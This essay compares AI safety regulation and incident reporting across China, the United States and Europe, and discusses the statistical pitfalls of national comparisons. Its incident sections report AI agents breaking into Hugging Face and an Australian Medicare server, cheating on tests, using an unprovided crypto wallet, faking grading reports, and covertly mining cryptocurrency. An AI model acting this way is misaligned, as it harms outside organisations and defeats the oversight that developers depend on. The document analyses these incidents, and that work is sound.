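Chinese and American developers do not work in isolation, which makes similar results harder to interpret. In a single experiment, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) used two models from Alibaba, one from Google and one from Meta, trained them with a method that DeepSeek introduced, and took its programming problems from Google DeepMind.

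The sandboxes that companies use to contain AI agents also have parts in common. Moonshot's run on Firecracker, which Amazon wrote for its own cloud service, and so do some of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek has published some of its storage software as part of the project that powers Moonshot's sandboxes. A flaw in a shared part could cause failures at both companies.

Qian argues that companies in both countries also begin by training their models on largely the same, mostly Western, internet, because only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese. This overlap may matter less as developers put more of their computing power into later stages of training, which use more specialised data. Researchers also carry knowledge between the countries, though mostly towards the United States. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. The head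 of Moonshot is among those who went back to China.

Safety research also crosses between China and the West. DeepSeek's explanation of its controls on agents cites a 2016 paper on AI safety whose first author, Dario Amodei, now runs Anthropic. In September 2026 Zeng Yi, who directs a Beijing institute for AI safety, presented foreign research on catastrophic risks to Communist Party officials through the Party newspaper Study Times. According to Colville, Zeng cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's trouble controlling their agents and argued that nobody should deploy AI more intelligent than humans until it is known to be controllable.

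The most disputed route is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3. Fudan University, in Shanghai, describes a White House memorandum that alleges "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign actors, mainly in China. The allegations come from a government that treats China as a rival, but The Decoder notes that distillation would explain K3's uneven results. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn much more about programming than about breaking into computers. A shortage of computing power might also explain this pattern.

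If the allegation is true, Chinese models will develop differently from American ones, not just a few months later. They could become good general agents long before they become good hackers, so their failures could come in a different order.

Because of this sharing, national records are not independent. If ten models all cheat, and the results for any two have a correlation of 0.5, together they provide about as much evidence as two independent models (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8). Cheating by agents in both countries is therefore weaker evidence that the training method always produces cheating, since one model could have learned to cheat from another's outputs. It still counts against explanations that treat cheating as uniquely American or Chinese.

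### What shared causes leave open

Even if agents everywhere have the same tendency to cheat, countries may differ in how well they contain it, whether they release models that have it, and how they respond when something goes wrong. Containment may be one reason the incidents that DeepSeek disclosed damaged only its own systems, while OpenAI's agents broke into another company. DeepSeek limits each sandbox to an approved list of sites and blocks all other traffic. Moonshot moved its agents into separate virtual machines after they crashed sandboxes that shared an operating system. *Arctic-SWE* explains that an agent can turn off some network settings, so the block has to be somewhere the agent cannot change it.

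The danger a fault poses can depend on how the model is released. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) warns customers of "excessive proactiveness", meaning the model may make unexpected decisions on their behalf, and advises them to write stricter limits into the model's instructions. Moonshot cannot correct the fault in copies people have already downloaded.

Countries may differ most in how they respond. Z.ai used to publish a list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, but it removed the list and now says it will report future findings through state databases. Colville connects the change to Beijing's rules on disclosing such flaws. He also thinks a Chinese company in the position of OpenAI or Hugging Face would be less likely to tell the public, because the rules direct it to report to the authorities.

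The two governments have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but Thorbecke doubts it will be reliable. When the Pentagon tried to use a crisis line during the dispute over a Chinese spy balloon in 2023, Beijing declined the call.

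## How technology regulation is compared across countries

Blaming a country for an AI failure implies a comparison, even if the writer mentions only one country. For example, calling the Hugging Face break-in American implies that it was less likely to happen elsewhere. For decades, researchers have compared how countries handle risky technology, mostly by studying rules on chemicals, food, medicines and pollution. Some drew confident conclusions about national character, but one large study casts doubt on many of those conclusions.

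### Sorting countries into types

The broadest method is a typology. The researcher takes in laws, court cases, company histories and political ideas, and gives each country a label. The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2024), in *Digital Empires*, sorts the regulation of digital technology into three models:

- The American model is market-driven. It protects free speech and the incentive to innovate, and expects the government to step in mainly for national security.
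- The Chinese model is state-driven. The government uses technology to make the country richer and to keep the Communist Party in control.
- The European model is rights-driven. The government steers the digital economy to protect people's fundamental rights and share the benefits fairly.

Bradford accepts that each model contains parts of the others, but argues that each government tends to fall back on its own principles when it faces a hard choice. This makes the labels reasonable first guesses, but they can fit opposite policies, so they are hard to refute and can't predict which of those policies a government will choose. Chinese regulators regulated technology companies lightly for years and then used antitrust law against Alibaba and Tencent, and Bradford counts both policies as state-driven because both served the state. The American government blocked two Anthropic models in June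 2026, which still fits the market-driven label because the label makes an exception for national security.

Counting words has its own problems, although it looks more objective. In the doctoral dissertation *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, Du (2025) counted how often official AI documents mentioned various themes and arrived at much the same three models. Binding legislation made up 37.9 per cent of China's mentions of regulatory approaches, and international cooperation made up 34.7 per cent of America's mentions of global issues. These are shares of different totals, so they do not show which country cares more about either topic. Governments can also mention a policy often and do little about it.

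The technology analyst Dan Wang offers a simpler contrast in his 2025 book *Breakneck*. China Books Review (2025) summarizes it as one between China, an engineering state that applies brute force to every job, and the United States, a lawyerly society in which procedure stops everything. Wang relies mostly on what he has seen and read. *How China Builds* (Sisson, 2026) describes the book as part autobiography and part travelogue, and *Book Review*, a sympathetic piece on the blog Noahpinion, notes that Wang tends to argue from anecdotes and examples.

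The figures poorly fit the contrast between a China run by engineers and an America run by lawyers. In Made in China Journal's *Engineers, Lawyers, and the Costs of 'Building'*, Aoqi Wu cites a count of engineers in the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. Their share fell from 70 per cent in 2002 to 20 per cent in 2017, then rose to 33 per cent in 2022, but China did not stop building when the share fell. Lawyers are also not new to American government. According to the Revolving Door Project's *On the Optimal Ratio of Engineers to Lawyers* (2025), six of the first eight presidents were lawyers, while only three of the latest eight went to law school.

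Wu also suggests that Wang may have mistaken a stage of development for national character. Americans built their transcontinental railways in the 1860s with land grants and brute force, and added most of the legal protections later. American commentators have made the same mistake before. Project Syndicate's *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China’s Rise* (2025) recalls that 40 years earlier they worried that lawsuits were holding America back while Japan's best minds solved problems.

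Bradford and Wang also characterise the United States in nearly opposite ways. Bradford describes a country that distrusts government interference, while Wang describes one held back by procedure. Both could be right, because Bradford writes about internet companies and Wang writes largely about railways, bridges and factories. But in that case each description applies to only part of the economy. An AI company might find it easy to release a model in the United States but hard to build the data centre that runs it.

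### Following disputes through history

Historical comparison covers fewer questions in much more detail. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and public policy at Harvard, has followed disputes over biotechnology, chemicals and climate change in several countries to see what convinces people in each. She calls this a country's civic epistemology, which *Civic Epistemologies* defines as the culturally specific way the public expects the state to produce, test and use knowledge.

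In *Judgment Under Siege*, Jasanoff (2005) separates three things that can make expert advice legitimate: the knowledge, the experts, and the committees or agencies through which they give advice. American debates concentrate on the knowledge, which both sides call "good science". The United States called Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops unscientific when it challenged the policy at the World Trade Organization. American critics also dismissed European precaution as politics, though it could be a legitimate response to uncertainty. Jasanoff finds Britain and Germany just as selective, each stressing one of the three at the expense of the others.

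Jasanoff (2011), in *Cosmopolitan Knowledge*, adds that even Western countries with closely connected histories test public knowledge differently, which is another reason not to treat "the West" as one case. Her approach could help explain why AI companies offer different kinds of reassurance in different countries. For example, people in one country might accept published test results, while people in another might first ask who appointed the testers.

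This method is better at showing what people in a country take for granted than at showing causes. Sudall (2022), in *Constructive Critique*, asks why scholars compare cultures at all if an approach that works in one cannot work in another, and complains that they do not test their claims against real-world evidence. The first objection goes too far, since a comparison can reveal that a familiar practice is a choice even if nobody can copy the alternative. The second is harder to answer, because a researcher who already knows how a dispute ended can usually find a national habit that seems to explain it.

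In The Regulatory Review's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, argues that the United States usually had stricter health, safety and environmental rules than Europe from 1960 to 1990, and that Europe has usually had the stricter rules since. His American examples include car emissions, pesticides and the approval of new drugs. His European examples include hormones in beef, genetically modified crops and toxic chemicals.

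Vogel gives three reasons for the change. European voters became more alarmed about such risks than Americans did. American politicians split along party lines over regulation, while European leaders on both the left and right supported it. American officials increasingly had to justify new rules with formal risk assessments, while European officials could act on uncertain evidence under the precautionary principle. None of these is a fixed feature of national culture, so if Vogel is right, a country's attitude to risk can reverse within a generation.

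### Comparing legal texts

Reading two countries' rules side by side is the most direct method, and AI policy researchers use it often. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They included regulations, standards, company white papers and the technical papers that accompany new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read them in the original languages and marked 430 passages by the risk or type of rule they concerned. They then judged how far the two countries agreed on each topic:

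| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; decisions nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
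| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

China and the United States agreed more about what could go wrong with AI than about what to do about it. Close reading also revealed differences that a keyword search would have missed. Both countries worry about AI and dangerous chemicals, but a Chinese state-linked think tank listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused instead on how much AI would add to a weapon-maker's abilities. Both countries also mention outside audits, which American documents treat as an independent check and an Alibaba white paper suggests for companies that cannot do the work themselves.

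The results depend heavily on which documents the study included. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order, which the Trump administration had rescinded by the time the study appeared. The study included 13 Chinese company documents but only three American ones. Siddiqui and colleagues left out rules made by American states and Chinese cities, but included two Chinese draft laws that scholars had written and no legislature had passed. They settled disagreements between readers by discussion and did not calculate how often the readers agreed. Above all, the study covered what governments and companies announced and could not check what they did afterwards.

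### Scoring a random sample of risks

Many people believe that Europe is more cautious than the United States. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) is the most thorough test of this belief. Earlier researchers had mostly compared a few prominent cases or a single industry. Hammitt and colleagues instead set out to list all the risks that either side might regulate and pick from the list at random.

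They gathered every risk ranking and risk-perception study they could find in English. These 252 sources contained 11,992 entries. They removed entries about other regions and those that no government could regulate, such as "friend does not appreciate a gift". After merging duplicates, they had 2,878 risks, including crime, medicines, pollution and dangerous jobs, and drew 100 at random.

Two of the researchers then independently judged whose rules on each risk were stricter in each year from 1970 to 2004. The score *s* was +1 if Europe's were stricter, −1 if America's were, and 0 if the two were equal or the researchers could not tell. They also rated their confidence *w* from 0 to 3, so that doubtful judgements would count for less:

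Weighted score = *s* × *w* ÷ 3

If Europe regulated a risk first, it scored +1 every year until the United States caught up, so both early action and strict rules raised the score. Laws in individual American states and European countries could also count if they were earlier or stricter than federal or EU laws.

Over the whole period, the average weighted score was +0.04 and the average unweighted score was −0.02, on a scale from −1 to +1. Neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990. Between the first five years and the last five, the weighted average rose by 0.06 and the unweighted average by 0.12. A change of that size would result if three to six of the 100 risks switched from stricter American rules to stricter European ones.

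The individual risks followed many different patterns:

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shifted towards Europe | 21 |
| Shifted towards the United States | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another pattern | 12 |

Only five of the 21 shifts towards Europe were complete reversals. In nine, the two sides began equal and Europe became stricter, and in the other seven, Europe caught up with stricter American rules. One of the 14 shifts towards the United States was a complete reversal. If a reversal counts as two steps and any other shift as one, Europe moved 26 steps and the United States 15, a net change of 0.11 per risk towards Europe. Hammitt and colleagues concluded that there are "no simple or categorical national styles of regulation".

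The researchers counted uncertain cases as ties, which favours a finding of no difference. For 12 of the 33 risks in the table's first row, they had found no information about regulation on either side. The study could also have exaggerated the trend, because the team worked in the United States and had more trouble finding old European rules than old American ones. This would make America look stricter in the 1970s than it was.

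The study also compared laws as written and did not examine their enforcement. Because it ends in 2004, it cannot show whether Europe's later laws on data and AI mark a real change.

### Why famous cases mislead

Vogel's book and the 2005 study reach different conclusions mainly because they chose their cases differently. *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues, 2013), a reply to reviewers, compares Vogel's book with a longer one by Wiener and colleagues that includes the random sample. The two books nearly always reach the same conclusion about the risks they both examine. Both find that Europe has been stricter since 1990 on beef hormones, genetically modified food, climate change and chemicals. But Wiener and colleagues also studied tobacco, fine particles in the air, terrorism and the spread of mad cow disease through donated blood, and on all of these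 the United States became stricter.

Each case study can therefore be accurate while the conclusion drawn from all of them is wrong. If someone picked four risks at random from the 2005 sample, all four would be ones that shifted towards Europe only about once in 655 attempts:

(21 ÷ 100) × (20 ÷ 99) × (19 ÷ 98) × (18 ÷ 97) ≈ 0.0015

Four cases in which Europe was more cautious would look like strong evidence of a European trend, but a writer looking for such cases could easily find them. Famous disputes are especially risky evidence because they often become famous by fitting a story that people already believe. *The Reality of Precaution* (Fabry and Garbasso, 2014), a summary of the longer book, attributes the belief in a more cautious Europe largely to "stereotypes and generalisations".

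Vogel defended his claim by saying that he meant only important risks caused by business. Wiener and colleagues checked the 80 risks in their sample that business causes at least indirectly, and again found only five complete reversals. They also point out that tobacco and fine particles, which kill more people than most of the risks in either book, are both evidence against his claim. They answer the objection about business better than the one about importance, because nobody has weighted the whole sample by the harm each risk does.

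Vogel's general claim also doesn't require complete reversals, so counting all the shifts is a fairer test. There were 21 towards Europe and 14 towards the United States. But if each shift had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten.

Wiener and colleagues also question Vogel's use of formal assessments of new rules as an explanation. The United States began requiring these assessments at least a decade before 1990, so they can hardly explain a change that began around then. The EU adopted similar assessments from 2001, when by Vogel's account it should have been moving the other way.

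It would be fairer to compare countries' rules on a random sample of AI risks than to take the EU's famous AI law as proof that Europe is stricter about AI in general, as many people do. The sample would come from a list of risks in Chinese, American and European sources. The list would have to include Chinese-language sources from the start, or it would leave out risks that worry only Chinese writers.

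### Problems that affect every comparison

A comparison of the United States, China and the EU has only three cases, however well the risks are sampled. An equation with a constant and two causes can fit almost any three outcomes exactly, even if neither cause has any effect. China differs from the United States in its political system, its supply of advanced chips, how far its companies lag in capability and its use of open weights, so any of these could explain why the best-known AI break-in was American.

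Researchers also weaken their comparisons when they choose cases by outcome. If every company whose agents escaped was racing its competitors, that would be weak evidence that racing leads to escapes unless companies whose agents stayed in their sandboxes were under less competitive pressure. Such a study also misses companies that keep their failures private.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring facts about a person or firm from the average of its country. Suppose that in one country, one company scores 90 for safety and four score 50, while in another, all five companies score 55. The first country has the higher average, 58, but four of its five companies score lower than any in the second. In AI, an example would be assuming that Mistral must be careful because European law is strict.

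Measurement equivalence means that an indicator measures the same thing in every country compared. A simple way to picture it is to suppose that what a researcher records depends on the true level of safety as follows:

Recorded score = *a* + *b* × true level

Here *a* is the score a country would get with no safety, and *b* is how much the score rises with each unit of real safety. To tell from the scores which of two countries is safer, a researcher needs *a* and *b* to be the same in both. If only *b* is the same, but each country's *a* stays constant over time, the researcher can still compare how much each country has improved.

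Even standards based on physical measurements can be hard to compare. American rules on ozone in the air allowed one breach a year and European rules allowed 26, but the European limit was lower. Hammitt and colleagues note that it is hard to tell which was stricter without knowing how ozone levels varied over the year. Counting published safety policies would have a similar problem, because Chinese companies may give their regulator information that American companies give the public.

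Translation can distort comparisons that count how often a term appears in different countries' rules. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a search for it in Chinese AI rules would turn up passages on computer security and political stability that an English search for "safety" would miss.

Countries also copy one another. Francis Galton, a Victorian statistician, raised this issue, now called Galton's problem, in the 1880s after hearing a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. He objected that if some of those societies had borrowed a custom from others, they did not count as separate evidence about what caused it.

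Regulators often borrow from other jurisdictions. Vogel reports that California and other American states have modelled rules on Europe's, and that many global companies follow European standards everywhere. Bradford earlier coined the term "Brussels effect" for the influence of EU law on other countries' rules, according to the review *Anu Bradford, Digital Empires* (2024). In AI, a Tencent white paper refers to American model evaluations, so if Chinese companies adopt similar tests, they may have got the idea from reading about the American ones rather than reached the same view independently.

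### Choosing cases that can separate the causes

Choosing cases carefully can reduce some of these problems. In a most-similar design, the researcher picks cases that are alike in nearly every way except the suspected cause, and checks whether the outcomes differ. An example is the comparison of the Fukushima and Onagawa nuclear plants, which had different owners but were in the same country and had the same regulator.

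To test whether national institutions affect AI safety, a researcher could pair a Chinese and an American company of similar size. Each would have an open-weight model of similar ability, trained by reinforcement learning to write software. Outside testers would run both models in the same sandbox, and the researcher would compare what each company had tested and disclosed before release. If several such pairs differed in the same direction, national institutions would become a more likely cause. Good pairs would be hard to find because Chinese companies have less access to advanced chips, and a company might skip tests because it lacks computing power rather than because of its government's rules.

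In a most-different design, the researcher picks cases that have the same outcome but little else in common, and looks for other factors they share. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Britain's AI Security Institute differ in country, funding and purpose, but all three have had agents overstep the limits of a test. Commercial pressure is therefore unlikely to be a necessary cause, while a shared training method remains a possible one.

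But in this design the researcher chooses cases by their outcome, which makes it easier to rule out a necessary cause than to establish a sufficient one. To establish a sufficient cause, the researcher would also have to look for agents with the same training that stayed within their limits. The three cases may not be fully independent either, because a government institute tests models that companies have built.

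## What public incident records can show about each country

Most of the publicly known cases of AI agents breaking into other people's systems involve American models. It is tempting to conclude that American AI is more dangerous, but the number of incidents the public hears about depends on four things:

Public incidents = exposure × failure rate × share detected × share disclosed

Exposure is how much people use a technology. For agents, a natural unit of exposure is the run, which is one agent's attempt at one task. The failure rate is the fraction of runs that go wrong. The developer or a victim detects some of those failures, and the public learns about some of the detected ones. Of these quantities, only the failure rate describes how safe the agents are.

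An example with invented numbers shows how misleading the count can be:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 100 |
| Share detected | 50% | 50% |
| Share disclosed | 80% | 10% |
| Public incidents | 40 | 5 |

Suppose country A's agents fail half as often as country B's, but A has eight times as many public incidents. Adjusting for the number of runs alone does not make the comparison accurate. A still has four public incidents per 100,000 runs and B has one, so B's agents look four times as safe even though they fail twice as often.

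### How much the agents run

No country publishes its total number of agent runs. OpenAI has said it searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for past misbehaviour, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the team that built the Chinese agent ROME, reports that the team trained it on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks. ROME is based on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The OpenAI and ROME figures are not comparable, because the first covers a large company's testing and training and the second covers one model's training data. But Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips, so they probably run fewer agents, which by itself would reduce the number of incidents recorded in China.

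It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face usually counts as a single case, although about 700 agents joined it. In another case, OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a little-used German website about programming, to swap tips on cheating in tests. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that independent researchers found more than 15,000 edits by agents there. Dividing OpenAI's published cases by its billions of runs would therefore not give a meaningful failure rate.

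### What developers notice

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that the company took months to discover or disclose them. The last four cases OpenAI added all happened in June, but it did not know about three of them until August or September. In one, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and used the money to complete a task.

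Automated checks missed some of this behaviour. In another June case, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The AI model that graded the agent's work did not consistently flag this and marked some of the answers correct. In a case from 6 October, a grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs. It published the October case within ten days, so the delays may be getting shorter.

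The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had told an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute and turned to a Medicare statistics website. There it found a way to make the server run its commands, and it retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

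OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days later. Australian government systems had missed it too, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If OpenAI had not searched its old records, the public might never have learned of the breach.

The ROME team had more luck with detection. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alerts about traffic from the team's training servers. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. When the alerts recurred, they compared the times with the agent's training records and found that the traffic occurred during runs in which the agent was using tools and executing code.

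The agent had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside computer and diverted processors from training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do these things, and its tasks did not require them. Security systems stopped the activity, and there was no evidence that the agent had established itself on the outside computer, according to *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times.

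The Chinese paper on ROME appeared in December 2025, months before the Hugging Face break-in, and described the agent's behaviour as outside the intended sandbox. Colville found that Chinese technical papers from 2026 disclosed no escape from a properly secured sandbox, but this finding does not cover the earlier ROME paper. ROME's sandbox was also probably not properly secured, since it let the agent connect to an unknown computer. The team's account does not give the number of runs affected, so ROME's failure rate is unknown.

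### What American companies disclose

No American law required OpenAI to tell the public about the German website. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover such events. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, for example, has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" since January 2026, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. An AI system that deceives its developer counts only if it does so outside a test and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

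California's approach resembles China's in that developers make these reports to a state agency, not to the public. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress on 25 June, would require companies to disclose significant AI incidents, according to CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident to its AI Office, and two days for the most severe incidents. The European Commission confirmed it had received a report from OpenAI about the German website but would not say when. According to Nolan, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and one said the company had refused to answer.

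When no law requires them to publish incidents, American companies often disclose them because someone else has found them. Hugging Face announced the break-in to its systems before OpenAI did. OpenAI confirmed the activity on the German website only after Reuters reported it. It acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of shared software, only after outsiders made it public. Fortune (2026) found signs of the agents at other sites, including Vanderbilt University, where their requests had put a user's access key in a public log.

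OpenAI said it did not disclose the activity on the German website because it did not consider it a security incident and had already reported similar behaviour, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI treated the Hugging Face break-in as a conventional security incident and published an account the day after identifying its agents as the source. How a company classifies a case can therefore affect whether it discloses the case within a day or leaves it unmentioned for weeks.

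Even when OpenAI decided to notify someone, it was slow. It waited 29 days after recording the Medicare breach, then emailed the agency Services Australia at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI's chief strategy officer later apologised for the company's handling of the incident at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

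On 16 September OpenAI introduced *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary system for publishing cases of misalignment in its models. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no deadline, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*. Cases that affect outsiders are treated as complex, which may be why the first six reports did not appear to include the Medicare breach, as Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes. There can be good security reasons to let a victim repair its systems before a case is published, but the public may then wait longest for the cases that matter most to it. OpenAI also warned that its reports do not show how often its models misbehave.

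Anthropic, Meta and China's Moonshot all reported incidents months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express.

According to CNAS, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research explained that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than those inside their own systems. The American record is therefore probably more complete for break-ins at other organisations than for failures that stayed inside a company.

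### What Chinese companies disclose

Under China's 2025 rules on cybersecurity incidents, the authorities could have a fuller record of serious cases than the American government has, but outsiders cannot see it. Colville notes that the rules tell victims as well as developers to report to the authorities, so even a break-in at another Chinese company could stay private.

Other Chinese rules limit what people can publish about software flaws. Researchers may not publish details before a repair is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023). Since September 2021, companies have also had to report a flaw to the ministry within 48 hours of discovering it, whereas reporting in the United States is voluntary. In December 2021, the Chinese authorities enforced the reporting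 rule by suspending a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, which had failed to tell the ministry about a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software.

These rules cover flaws rather than misbehaving agents. But an agent that breaks into a system usually exploits a flaw, so a Chinese company might be unable to publish a full account of the break-in until someone had fixed the flaw.

Z.ai's withdrawn security ledger illustrates how little outsiders can check. On 14 August 2026, it recorded 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, but only 53 of the flaws were public. Homeland Security News Wire infers from the withdrawal that the government may stop Chinese companies from disclosing information even when they want to. Z.ai may also have worried that the ledger would help attackers, since it showed that there were more than 2,000 unpublished flaws. The ledger listed weaknesses that Z.ai's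 model had found in other people's software, not failures by the model, so its removal is evidence about disclosure rather than safety.

### The missing Chinese case

No known Chinese case matches the Hugging Face incident. Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents, interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with China's AI industry, and found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that nobody outside knows whether China has had a similar incident, because incidents "might not be publicly reported".

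The invented countries can show how much this silence should count. In Country A, where half of all failures are detected and 80 per cent of those are disclosed, a failure has a 40 per cent chance of becoming public. In Country B the chance is 5 per cent. Suppose an observer starts out thinking it equally likely that a company has or has not had one serious break-in, and then hears nothing. The probability that there was a break-in becomes:

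- in Country A, 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 1) = 37.5 per cent
- in Country B, 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1) ≈ 48.7 per cent

When few incidents in a country become public, a lack of reports hardly changes the estimate of how many occurred. Nobody knows what share become public in China, but there are reasons to think it is low for incidents inside the country. Besides the reporting rules, Colville cites a well-documented decline in public information about Chinese emergencies under Xi Jinping. Reuters also notes that Chinese AI companies have faced less scrutiny than American ones, and fewer calls from employees to slow down.

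The lack of known Chinese cases is better evidence about attacks on foreign targets than about incidents within China. If a Chinese agent had broken into Hugging Face, the American company could have announced the intrusion, as it did in July with the one by OpenAI's agents, and Chinese rules would probably not have prevented the announcement. The victim would still have had to notice the intrusion and trace it to a Chinese developer, and Hugging Face could not at first trace its intrusion to OpenAI. The lack of known cases is therefore some reason to doubt that Chinese agents have often caused serious damage abroad, but very little reason to doubt that they have escaped within China.

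The ROME paper also shows that Chinese developers sometimes volunteer embarrassing facts. It describes the tunnel and the cryptocurrency mining at length, and calls current models "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability". This is only one example, so it doesn't show how often other teams leave such incidents unreported.

### Incident databases

Several organisations record AI incidents from around the world, but their databases have the same gaps as public reporting. The AI Incident Database, run by an American non-profit, relies on people to submit published reports, which its editors check and group into incidents. Most of the reports are in English, so the database is more likely to miss an accident that only Chinese newspapers covered.

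The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that classifies news articles and presents AI-written summaries. An event counts as an incident if harm has occurred and as a hazard if harm could plausibly follow. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) is a hazard because OpenAI was warning about future models that had not yet hurt anyone. A company that openly discusses a danger can therefore have more entries in the monitor than one that keeps quiet about the same danger.

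The monitor can also count one set of events twice. One entry, *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer*, is dated 28 July 2026, and another, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*, is dated three days later. Both cover the attack on Hugging Face and a related intrusion involving Modal, a cloud computing company. The later summary reports breaches at both companies but states that no agents left OpenAI's network, which is hard to reconcile. Anyone who counts entries by country without reading them would add two incidents to the American total.

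Some real entries are also hard to assign to one country. One on the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI models* page concerns a Chinese state-linked system for monitoring criticism of the government on Western social media. Its makers are believed to have built it on Llama, a model published by the American company Meta. OpenAI, also an American company, discovered it because a developer had used OpenAI's technology to fix the system's code.

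The clearest measured imbalance is in a smaller collection, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. METR had an AI agent search public documents and included every individual incident they described in enough detail, except tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Of the 24 incidents, 21 came from Anthropic, three from OpenAI, and none from Google, Meta or the Chinese developers.

Anthropic's share, 87.5 per cent, reflects the long reports it publishes with each new model. All 21 of its incidents came from these reports, including 13 from the report on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Treating the list as a safety ranking would put Anthropic last, although it came first in the Future of Life Institute's ranking of company practices. The imbalance is between companies, but a comparison of countries based on this list would attribute all known incidents to the United States.

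### Undercounting in older industries

A legal duty to report would help, but experience in other industries suggests that it would not make national counts reliable. In 2004 the Chinese government began setting each province yearly limits, known as "death ceilings", on deaths from several kinds of accident. Exceeding a ceiling could hurt officials' chances of promotion. In a study published in 2017, the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared provinces' reported deaths with their ceilings.

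Fisman and Wang's test relied on the fact that officials can't control accidents precisely. If officials reported honestly, about as many provinces should finish slightly above their ceiling as slightly below it. Instead, they found a sharp drop in the number of reported totals just above the ceiling, in every category of accident. Real safety improvements could lower totals overall, but would be unlikely to produce a sudden drop right at the level where officials' careers were at risk. The most likely explanation is that some officials manipulated the figures.

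A 2011 study by Guoqing Hu and colleagues compared Chinese police figures on road deaths with death registrations for 2002 to 2007. The death rate based on registrations was about twice the rate based on police figures. Road deaths also fell over the period in the police figures but not in the registrations.

Large undercounts occur in the United States too. American employers must record serious workplace injuries, and the government estimates national totals from a survey of those records. Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues (2006) matched the survey's records for Michigan with workers' compensation claims and other sources, and estimated that the national system missed about 68 per cent of the state's work-related injuries and illnesses.

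Some of those gaps came from the survey's design, which left out groups such as the self-employed, but pressure on the people who report also contributes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed doctors and nurses who treat workers and reported in 2009 that more than a third had been pressured to give insufficient treatment to hide or play down an injury.

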